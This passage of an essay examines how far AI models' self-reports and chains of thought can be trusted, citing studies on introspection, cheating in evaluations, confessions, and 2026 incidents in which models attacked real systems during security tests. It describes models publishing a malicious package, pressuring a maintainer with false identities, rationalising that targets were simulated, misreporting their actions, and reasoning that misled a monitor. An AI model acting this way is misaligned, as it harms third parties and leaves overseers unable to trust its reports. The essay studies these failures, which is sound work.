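| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The last row comes from characters whose weights the models had not seen during the training on reports, so the models had learned something about reporting weights in general and weren't just repeating answers. In a further experiment, the same training improved their reports of preferences they had before learning Macbeth's or Thor's.

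This is the best evidence so far that a model can be right about what drives its choices when an outsider relying on common sense would guess wrong. But an outsider with the record of the model's choices could calculate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues checked the reports. They also don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models both to choose low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes them, without the second depending on the first.

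As with the people choosing homes, the reports concern how a model generally chooses. Nobody asked GPT-4o why it had picked a particular condo.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A model writes its chain of thought while it works on a problem, so we might expect it to be more reliable than an explanation given afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether chains of thought include what determines a model's answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

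Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the professor's hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning argued for A on other grounds and gave no sign that the hint had influenced the answer.

The agent's record might have the same gap if a standing instruction caused the deletion but the chain of thought covered only whether the file was a copy. The agent's later report could then match the chain of thought perfectly, and both would be wrong about the cause.

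These tests are well suited to finding omissions, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing any working. It might have to write more down when the task takes many steps. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that tests which change the input and watch the output are unreliable for language models, since an answer can change when a comma is removed or when the same question is run twice. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the hint caused it, which is a good reason to run each question many times. But this unreliability doesn't explain why the working so rarely mentions the hint when the hint clearly has an effect across many questions.

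### The wording of the question

*Verbal Reports as Data* suggests that people report best on what they have just attended to. A small, self-published study, *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), tested whether it matters if a model names its influences before or after it answers. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its prediction, written down in advance, was that the models would admit an influence more often before answering than after.

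The models estimated 30 quantities, such as the population of Senegal, which is about 18 million. The question included a claim that some sources put the population at 54 million. In one version, the model listed anything in the prompt that could bias its estimate before giving the estimate. In the other, it gave the estimate first.

The models named the planted number as a possible source of bias in practically every trial, regardless of the order. But in 52 of the 60 combinations of model and question, the number had not noticeably shifted the model's usual estimate.

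That is a fair answer, since a false figure could bias anyone. The study therefore included a second round that asked only for things that had actually changed the estimate. In that round, the models named the number in 8.9% of trials when they listed influences first and in 5.0% when they gave the estimate first.

These rarer reports were informative. The estimate moved at least 15% towards the planted number in 24 of the 360 trials, and the models named the number in 10 of those. They also named it in about 15 of the other 336, so they were about 9 times as likely to name it when the estimate had moved that far. But such trials were so rare that only about 40% of the reports naming the number came from them.

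Relying on these figures would be unwise. Only eight combinations of model and question showed a clear effect, and in seven of those the model's typical answer was exactly the planted number, as if it had accepted the source. An estimate can also be closer to the planted number by chance. The paper's opening still describes an effect of timing that its results rule out. Even so, the difference between "could" and "did" is probably too large to be an accident of the sample. Someone who asks the agent what might have led it to delete the file shouldn't treat the possibilities it lists as actual causes.

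*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) kept the question the same and changed other wording in the context. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every command, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium, which only returned a message to that effect.

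After using the tool, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect, and none for Opus. The drop came mostly from the tool's description, since a version with the same description and a bland message lowered the ratings as much. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when Szeider told them to ignore such language and go by whether their submissions were succeeding, although no submission succeeded in any of 200 runs.

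These ratings may not be false. A person who takes a sugar pill may really feel better, and the description may likewise have changed something inside the model that the rating tracks. Szeider allows for this and claims only that the ratings are no guide to how the task is going. The study also concerns ratings of a present state rather than reasons for an earlier act. But an agent explaining an earlier act draws on the same sort of context, which includes logs, error messages and a user's complaint, any of which may suggest an answer.

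### Admitting to cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was unusually well placed to check models' reports about real actions. It tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters, under rules that limit how they may do it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model in the analysis sometimes broke these rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. AISI used another model to find these cases by reading the full record, and estimated how many that model missed using examples that people had identified.

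When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge that they had. They described their actions as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each sometimes called their behaviour acceptable and sometimes unacceptable.

These failures probably have little to do with introspection. An agent that has just attacked the wrong machine can usually read the command in its own context, as can anyone with the log. AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules, and it uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. To answer "Did you cheat?", a model has to describe what it did and judge whether that was cheating. It can get the first right and the second wrong, so an answer of "no" is poor evidence that nothing happened.

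Models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. Such written reasoning is excellent evidence when it exists, but its absence shows little.

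OpenAI has tried to train models to admit when they break rules. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as an early proof of concept. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, researchers gave a version of GPT-5 Thinking tasks designed to provoke it into scheming, exploiting the scoring, or ignoring instructions.

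During training, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI's researchers score the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a bad answer doesn't reduce the reward that answer earned. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, four of them compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect the reward for doing so, and still keep the proceeds. They expect this to remove any incentive for the model to hide things.

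Courts give weight to statements against interest because people seldom make them falsely. OpenAI's method removes that safeguard, since the model isn't penalized for confessing and can be rewarded for it. The method relies instead on scoring, which works only if the scorer can tell a true confession from a false one. Researchers can do that with tasks they have designed to provoke a particular violation. For a violation that nobody can detect from outside, they would have to hope that the habit of confessing truthfully carries over. Plunkett and colleagues' results give some reason to think it might, because their models got better at reporting weights that the training hadn't covered.

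In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the confessions are also about whether the model followed its instructions in its latest response. Much of that can be seen in the text of the response, so a model could learn to report every broken rule without getting better at explaining why it broke them.

### What would count as introspection

Researchers interpret these results differently partly because they mean different things by introspection. Lindsey excludes what a model infers by rereading its own sentences, and also requires that the model in some way represent the state as its own. If we push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" just because that is now the most likely word. Lindsey's yes-or-no question is meant to exclude such cases, though he says he has only indirect evidence that the model represents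 the state as its own.

Singh and colleagues require introspection to involve a computation about another of the model's computations. They point out that a model also uses its own internal values when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They argue that correct answers, however many, can't establish introspection without evidence about the mechanism. The circuit that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies in Gemma is a first step, but they think it might still be an ordinary anomaly detector.

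Song and colleagues use a strict version of the outside-observer test. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model has privileged access only if its reports are more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, ran a looser version. They asked models to predict their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning, for instance which word would come fifth in their answer or how they would eventually decide a moral dilemma. They also asked other models to make the same predictions about each model. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.021).

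However, the other models had not studied the behaviour they were predicting, whereas the observers in Morris and colleagues' experiment saw all of a participant's choices. Lindsey's paper cites a study by Song and colleagues which found that models are good at predicting any model similar to themselves, and that being the same model gave no further advantage. A model may therefore predict its own answers well without any access to its internal states. Predicting its next answer is also easier for a model than explaining its last one, because it can make the prediction by starting to work out the answer.

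For someone deciding how much to rely on an agent's report, the dispute about mechanism matters less than how the report compares with outsiders' judgments. Even a sophisticated self-monitor would be useless to the research group if its reports contained only what was already in the log. The mechanism becomes important when the group wants to know whether accuracy in one kind of case will extend to another.

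### What the studies agree on

For a few of the questions in these studies, we can estimate a likelihood ratio from how often models said yes truly and falsely.

| Question | Said so when it was true | Said so when it was false | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there an injected thought, and what is it? (Claude Opus 4.1) | About 20% | 0 of 100 | Probably at least 7 |
| Has your computation changed? (eight small models) | No measurable difference | No measurable difference | 1 |
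| Could this number bias your estimate? (two Claude models) | 100% | 98% to 100% | About 1 |
| Did this number change your estimate? (the same two models) | 42% | 4.5% | About 9 |

AISI's results can't go in the table because they cover only runs in which the model cheated. We don't know how often a model confesses to cheating when it hasn't cheated, so we can't say how much a confession should raise our estimate of the chance that it cheated.

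The two high figures come from reports that models rarely make. In both cases the models failed to report most of the true instances, so their admissions were useful evidence but their denials were nearly worthless. The "could" question shows that this pattern does not hold for every question.

Researchers who disagree about introspection report similar failures. Lindsey says that failures remain the norm, and Lederman and Mahowald, who believe models can introspect, find that models make up most of the details. Critics accept that training can teach models to report some internal changes almost perfectly. Singh and colleagues suspect that such training installs a new mechanism for one task rather than a general ability, which would make a trained model's reports trustworthy only for things like those it was trained on.

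None of these experiments reproduces the deletion of the measurements. The closest are the tests with hints and planted numbers, because they also concern which part of the context changed a decision. In those tests, models usually left out the real influence and instead gave a convincing explanation of the same kind as "I took it for a leftover copy."

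## What happened when investigators relied on a model's own account?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

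Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and so put most of the blame on the test setup. Its evidence was the models' chains of thought, in which they regularly called the real internet a simulation.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) expressed less confidence in that explanation. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

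The July explanation was that the models thought the systems were simulated, and that this belief caused them to attack. Anthropic had relied on the models' own words for this. It then tested both claims with several other methods, most thoroughly on Claude Mythos 5, a very capable model that only selected organisations can use.

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in its run. It reached the real internet at around action 30, and by action 70 it had decided to publish a harmful software package in a public library that programmers install from. It published the package at around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real company's database. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. The library removed the package within an hour.

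### The written reasoning and the evidence

Investigators had the model's full chain of thought from the run. At action 81, the model wrote that something "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it considered whether it was in a simulation, and wrote that publishing the package in the real library would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and carried on. When the security firms' scanners later installed its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

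Someone who read only this text might well conclude that the model had made an honest mistake, because the text included the right question and a statement that the attack would be wrong if the library were real.

Anthropic therefore showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in the run, without what had come before, and asked whether it pointed to a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs pointed to a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the output as real in only three cases. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for another 27%.

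Anthropic describes the three cases as 1% of all actions, but three out of 1,880 is less than 0.2%. The percentage apparently refers to a smaller set of roughly 270 outputs, which Anthropic doesn't explain. Both figures are so far below 79% that the discrepancy doesn't matter much.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, however. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could ignore the question. The original model had also read an instruction saying that there was no internet access, which the copies hadn't seen. That instruction gave it a good reason to start out expecting a simulation, so some of the gap may reflect that reason rather than bias.

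But if the smoke keeps getting thicker, she should become less sure that it is a drill. Mythos 5 seems to have become more sure, based on its answers to questions Anthropic asked at different points in the run.

### Questions in the middle of the run

The researchers asked these questions by cutting off the transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a human, and having the model reply. The answers come from these replays rather than the original run, but they are still close to what the model would have said at the time, because the same model is reading the same text.

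The researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, only about 15% did. Around action 870, a summary replaced part of the conversation, and the share fell almost to zero. It stayed there while the model published the package. After a second summary, around action 1,690, the share jumped to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

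An investigator who asked only at action 1,400 would have heard that no real system was at risk, while one who asked at action 80 would usually have heard that real systems might be. The early answers count against the July explanation because they suggest the model could recognise the danger when it made its decision. They don't prove that it was thinking about the danger then, since the question may have made it consider a risk it would otherwise have ignored. The sudden changes after the summaries also suggest the answers depended heavily on how the context described the situation.

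How the researchers asked also made a difference. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. It was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic says neither effect is large and considers the second only weak evidence.

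Anthropic takes the private-note result to suggest that the model suppresses its concerns when it communicates with humans. Another possibility is that calling a question private implies there is something to confess, so the model looks harder for it or invents it. The private version might also have produced more admissions in a simulated test with no danger to anyone. Without that comparison, the result shows that the promise of privacy changed the answers, but not which answers were more honest.

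When the model admitted some chance of real harm, for instance 10%, the researchers then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers pointed out that it had also said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

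Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This seems a little too strong, because the second answer may be a sincere new judgement. But the challenge contained no evidence that the target was simulated. It was only that a 5% chance of harm was hard to reconcile with continuing, and the model resolved the conflict by changing the number. An investigator shouldn't treat either figure as a measurement of what the model had believed at the time.

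### Stronger signs that the target was real

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the systems were simulated, making that belief less plausible should make it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, often with one change, to see how often it acts the same way. This method doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its behavior.

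The researchers started replays from action 58, when the model was exploring and hadn't yet done anything harmful, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. In some replays, they added technical details that made the systems look more clearly real, and in others, details that made them look fake.

At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays whichever signs it saw. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the added evidence. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

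At the end of these replays, the researchers also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they might in 10% of unaltered replays, 17% of those with signs that the situation was real, and 3% of those with signs that it was fake. The difference between 10% and 17% is within the margin of error, so the change in what the model wrote while working is the stronger result.

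In another version, the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. With this line, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

So Mythos 5's beliefs had some influence on what it did. It apparently didn't need to be convinced that it was in a simulation to continue, as long as nothing had established that it wasn't. This is a much worse excuse than the one in the July explanation. The driver would have a poor defence if she had kept going only because nobody had proved that the cyclist wouldn't stop.

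Some of the model's original reasoning fits this account. Anthropic found five passages in which the model responded to signs that the internet was real by reasoning that its next step would work whether it was real or simulated. In none of them was the model considering a harmful action, so they are weak evidence of indifference to harm. The model also never ran a systematic test to find out whether the internet was real.

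The researchers suspected that the model kept going largely because it had already started. The original instructions had not specified which systems the model was allowed to interact with. The researchers therefore added a reminder not to interact with any system outside the task, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and a harmful action.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
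| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. A model's stated reasons are unlikely to include momentum, just as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The researchers' insertions may not look quite like anything the model would have met in the run, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. Each replay also began with a transcript in which Mythos 5 had already gone beyond its task, which may have encouraged it to continue. These are reasons not to treat 45% as the chance that the model would do this from a fresh start. They matter less when comparing replays that differ in only one detail.

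### Signs of unspoken doubt

The researchers also looked for signs that the model's internal activations were inconsistent with what it said. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a paragraph of English, and what they call the template lens, which measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word.

For 234 actions, the model explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. The second tool found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences that contained no such words. These traces appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

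If these readings are right, the model may have had doubts that it never wrote down. But Anthropic warns that the first tool can confabulate, and doesn't say how often the tool produces "this is real" when the model has no such doubt. Without that rate, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the 19%. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description said that a real checkout page had loaded, which might mean only that the page was working, not that the model thought it belonged to a real business.

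The same tool found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In some cases it described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was in fact writing an argument that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic calls the internal readings inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning. But it thinks the readings and the shifting answers together give some reason to question whether the model's stated confidence was genuine.

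The belief could also have been sincere but poorly founded. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. A model with that bias could honestly misread the evidence. Its report that it thought it was in a simulation would then be true, but an investigator could learn very little from it about whether the belief was reasonable or whether it caused the attack.

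Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than resampling or internal readings, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It relied on other AI models to classify most of the text, and it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. Its preference for the model's own words is understandable for finding out what a model was working on, since the model often writes this plainly in its chain of thought. The preference is harder to accept for finding out why Mythos 5 continued. There, the model's words led Anthropic to an explanation it later withdrew, and changing the evidence revealed the problem.

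### Answers shaped by the question

In another of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. In its chain of thought, the model described the website and its users as real, so a belief that they were simulated can't explain the attack.

During replays, researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the system. It said yes in 75% of its answers and was unsure in the rest. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every case that it had no permission. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%, then said it should have stopped as soon as it realised the system was real.

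The model was right to concede, because nobody had given it permission. But the second question had practically explained why the first answer was wrong, and had also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission, so the model could have worked out the right answer on the spot. An interviewer who stopped after the first question might report that the model believed it was authorised, while one who quoted only the second answer might report that the model had known it wasn't.

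Resampling helps choose between these. The researchers added different information to the transcript just before the attack and measured how often the model still interacted with the company's system. The last column includes only the more serious actions, such as changing data or trying to get around access controls.

| Information added | Any interaction | More serious actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
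| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large one. This supports the model's first answer, because if the model had already known it had no permission, being told so should have had less effect. But its reasoning raised the question of who owned the system or had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of the replays, so "I assumed I was allowed to" would probably be a more accurate report than "I judged that I was allowed to".

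The third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, spent much of its run testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The researchers later told the model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether this was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer and fully conceded it in 60% of them. In 28%, it also changed its mind and said the environment was real.

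These admissions seem to be right. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. When the researchers replayed its deliberation, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It had eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped attacking it, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so its stopping is weak evidence that it cared whether its targets were real.

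The admissions add little to this other evidence, because the question contained the accusation. To measure how strong they are as evidence, the researchers would have to make the same accusation about reasoning that wasn't biased and see how often the model agreed.

Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers about its own transcript, even though that transcript had the strongest evidence of bias of the three. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, admitted bias nearly every time when researchers presented all three incident transcripts as the model's own. Anthropic finds Mythos 5.1's forthright answers reassuring, but all three transcripts contained questionable reasoning, so the results don't show whether the newer models can recognise bias or simply agree when someone alleges it.

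### AISI's study of motivated reasoning

In a separate incident at AISI, the British institute whose study of cheating models appeared earlier, agents in security tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

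AISI's August *Incident Report* was more cautious than Anthropic had been in July. AISI said that it couldn't be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test, and that its findings so far were mixed. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes one reason for the difficulty. The model's reasoning described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation, but other users in the same conversation as real people.

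On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further investigation into why the model had done this. According to The Indian Express, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions up to that point. They either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. They also asked it whether the target was real, and read its chain of thought. Starting from the same summary let them compare what the model said with what it did in the same situation.

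When investigators asked, the model agreed that the attack would be harmful, but went ahead anyway. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. In its reasoning, the model justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue with its approach.

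AISI also found that the model's mistakes all went the same way. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Simple confusion should produce some mistakes in both directions, so this is good evidence of bias. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because a model that had learned to assume that everything is a simulation would make the same one-sided mistakes. The contrast between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence of a motive, because a model with that fixed assumption should also have said, when asked, that the attack would harm nobody.

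Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models did so in 0 to 13% of replays under similar conditions. Infobae reports that Mythos 5's rate fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

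The fall to 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that edited summaries made no difference. The two groups may have started from different points, and a warning about harm differs from a statement that someone is real. Anthropic's results suggest that timing matters a great deal, since similar information had a large effect before the attack and almost none afterwards. Anthropic again attributes this to momentum. In its progress notes, the model treated its strategy as settled, and it read those notes each time it continued.

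AISI found similar unauthorised behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Mythos 5 showed motivated reasoning more often than less capable Claude models did. The study covers only security tests, and models may behave differently if they suspect someone is testing them. AISI says the chain of thought alone can't establish what drove a model's actions, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about the model's training.

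### Reasoning that persuades other AI systems

A misleading chain of thought can also affect whether anyone notices an incident. Anthropic uses a Claude model to read the records of other Claude models and flag reckless behaviour. On the Mythos 5 transcript, this monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the statements that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no one was at risk. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

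METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered the same problem when it investigated OpenAI's incident that July. According to OpenAI, models in a security test had communicated through unauthorised channels and entered other organisations' systems. METR said the agents' reasoning had swayed the AI analysts it used. An OpenAI agent also falsely denied what it had done. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and permission to speak to employees about confidential matters.

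Removing the chain of thought doesn't always help a monitor. Although the chain of thought would have hidden one attack from the monitor, it was the only thing that revealed the attack by the internal research model. In that incident, Anthropic's monitor flagged passages in which the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. It flagged none of the messages, actions or results, perhaps because it is hard to tell from these alone that the model was harming anyone.

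## When does one episode of reasoning reveal a lasting tendency?

Suppose the research group confirms everything its agent said about the deleted file. The agent thought the file was a leftover copy, so it deleted the file without checking anything first. To decide whether to let the agent into its folders again, the group still needs to know how the agent tends to behave.

A tendency is how often an agent does something in particular circumstances. The agent might delete a file without checking in 60% of jobs where the disk is nearly full and the file has "old" in its name, in 5% of jobs where the file has an ordinary name, and in none where the instructions mention backups. Its overall rate depends on how often each kind of job comes up, so the rate can change when the agent moves to another team, even if the agent stays the same.

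### What one episode says about a rate

Suppose the group has no idea how often the agent skips the check on one kind of job, so it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then observes one such job, and the agent skips the check. An agent that skips it 80% of the time was four times as likely to do so as one that skips it 20% of the time, so a rate of 80% is now four times as probable as a rate of 20%.

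The probability of each rate is now proportional to the rate, and the probability that the true rate is below some value x is x². Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a range from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 16% to 99%. The group has learned little except that the rate probably isn't close to zero. If the agent had skipped the check in all of ten jobs, the range would narrow to between 72% and 99.8%.

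Even the conclusion that the rate is "not close to zero" depends on the starting assumption. If the group had expected a rate of about 10% from experience with similar agents (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9), one unchecked deletion would raise its estimate only to 18%, with a range from 2.5% to 45%.

These calculations also assume that the group picked the job without knowing how it would turn out. An episode that someone found by searching is weaker evidence about the rate, because a big enough search will find an example of almost anything. Anthropic found the first three of its security incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. A search of that size that missed nothing would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of something that happens once in 47,000 runs.

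The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found only one other case as severe, a fourth incident it had already identified in August. The relevant measure of the models' tendency to attack real systems is how often they did so in runs where they had a hacking task, an internet connection and no easy way to succeed. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give that rate either, since most of those runs presumably gave the models no occasion to attack.

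### A model that stopped once

In one episode, Anthropic's internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack. Someone who read only that passage might conclude that the model doesn't attack real targets once it recognises them. Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions at a time, sometimes after editing the transcript or writing the start of the model's next piece of reasoning.

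| Change before the rerun | Reruns in which the model stopped |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.5% |
| Edits that made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 14% |
| Opening that called the environment simulated | 0% |
| Opening that called the environment real | 100% |

The model apparently tends to stop once its reasoning includes the statement that the target is real, but it rarely reaches that conclusion by itself, so it does not tend to stop whenever the target is real. Some caution about the 100% figure is warranted because a sentence that researchers insert into a model's reasoning may work partly as an instruction.

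Anthropic also doesn't know what the 5.5% figure means for a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, some runs might never stop.

Of the nine models that the company ran from this point, only Mythos 5.1, at about 14%, stopped more often than the internal model. Mythos 5 stopped in under 1% of reruns, and the other six never did. So the original episode is poor evidence that the internal model usually stops, but it may be fair evidence that it stops more readily than most models. The comparison slightly favours the internal model, because the others were continuing a transcript they hadn't written.

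The attack disappeared when the researchers made a different change, telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun that started just after the original target went offline, the model gave up within four turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up in this way, but a configuration error blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run, and it also broke into other people's systems. An investigator could describe that model as cautious or reckless, depending on which part of the transcript she read.

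Anthropic also asked the internal model what it would do if it knew for certain that the target it was about to act on was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it wouldn't proceed. In 210 of those 225, it continued its task anyway, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

These answers may be true. A model that says "I wouldn't attack a real target" may well have that disposition and still attack a target it judges to be simulated. But the model itself judges whether the target is real, and here its judgment was biased. A listener who heard only that it wouldn't attack a real target would expect it to stop, but it stopped in at most 15 of the 225 cases, or 7%.

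### Intentions and character in people

People also fail to do what they say they will. Paschal Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined reviews covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they did. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, typically 47% of those who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did.

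This asymmetry probably arises because doing nothing is easy. Someone who doesn't intend to exercise only has to stay at home. But for a model in the middle of an attack, it is easier to carry on than to stop, which may be why its "no" predicted so little.

Intentions could also correlate with behaviour without causing it, for instance because people who already exercise intend to continue. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore pooled 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the officer persuades the driver to resolve to be more careful, the driver will probably become a little more careful, but less than her resolution suggests.

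Single acts are a weak guide to people's character too. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings, and found that a child's honesty in one setting was only weakly related to honesty in another. An average over many acts is a much better guide. If single acts correlate with each other at 0.2, the average of twenty acts should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of another twenty.

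American courts restrict such inferences. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 404, lawyers generally can't use a person's other acts to argue that he has a certain character and therefore acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. The argument infers a tendency from the other acts, then infers the disputed act from the tendency, and either inference can fail. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson explained that courts exclude such evidence because they fear juries will give it too much weight, not because it is irrelevant.

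The rule allows earlier acts as evidence of other things, such as knowledge or a plan. If the driver had hit a cyclist at the same junction a month before, a prosecutor couldn't use this to show she is a careless person, but might use it to show she knew cyclists ride out of that side road.

Rule 406 does allow evidence of a habit, meaning a regular response to a specific situation. The drafters' notes give the example of someone who goes down a particular staircase two stairs at a time. Because a habit has a narrow trigger and a high rate, it supports a prediction much better than a general trait like carelessness does. Unlike a court, the research group can test for a habit by putting its agent in the same situation a hundred times.

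### Models that predict or describe their own behaviour

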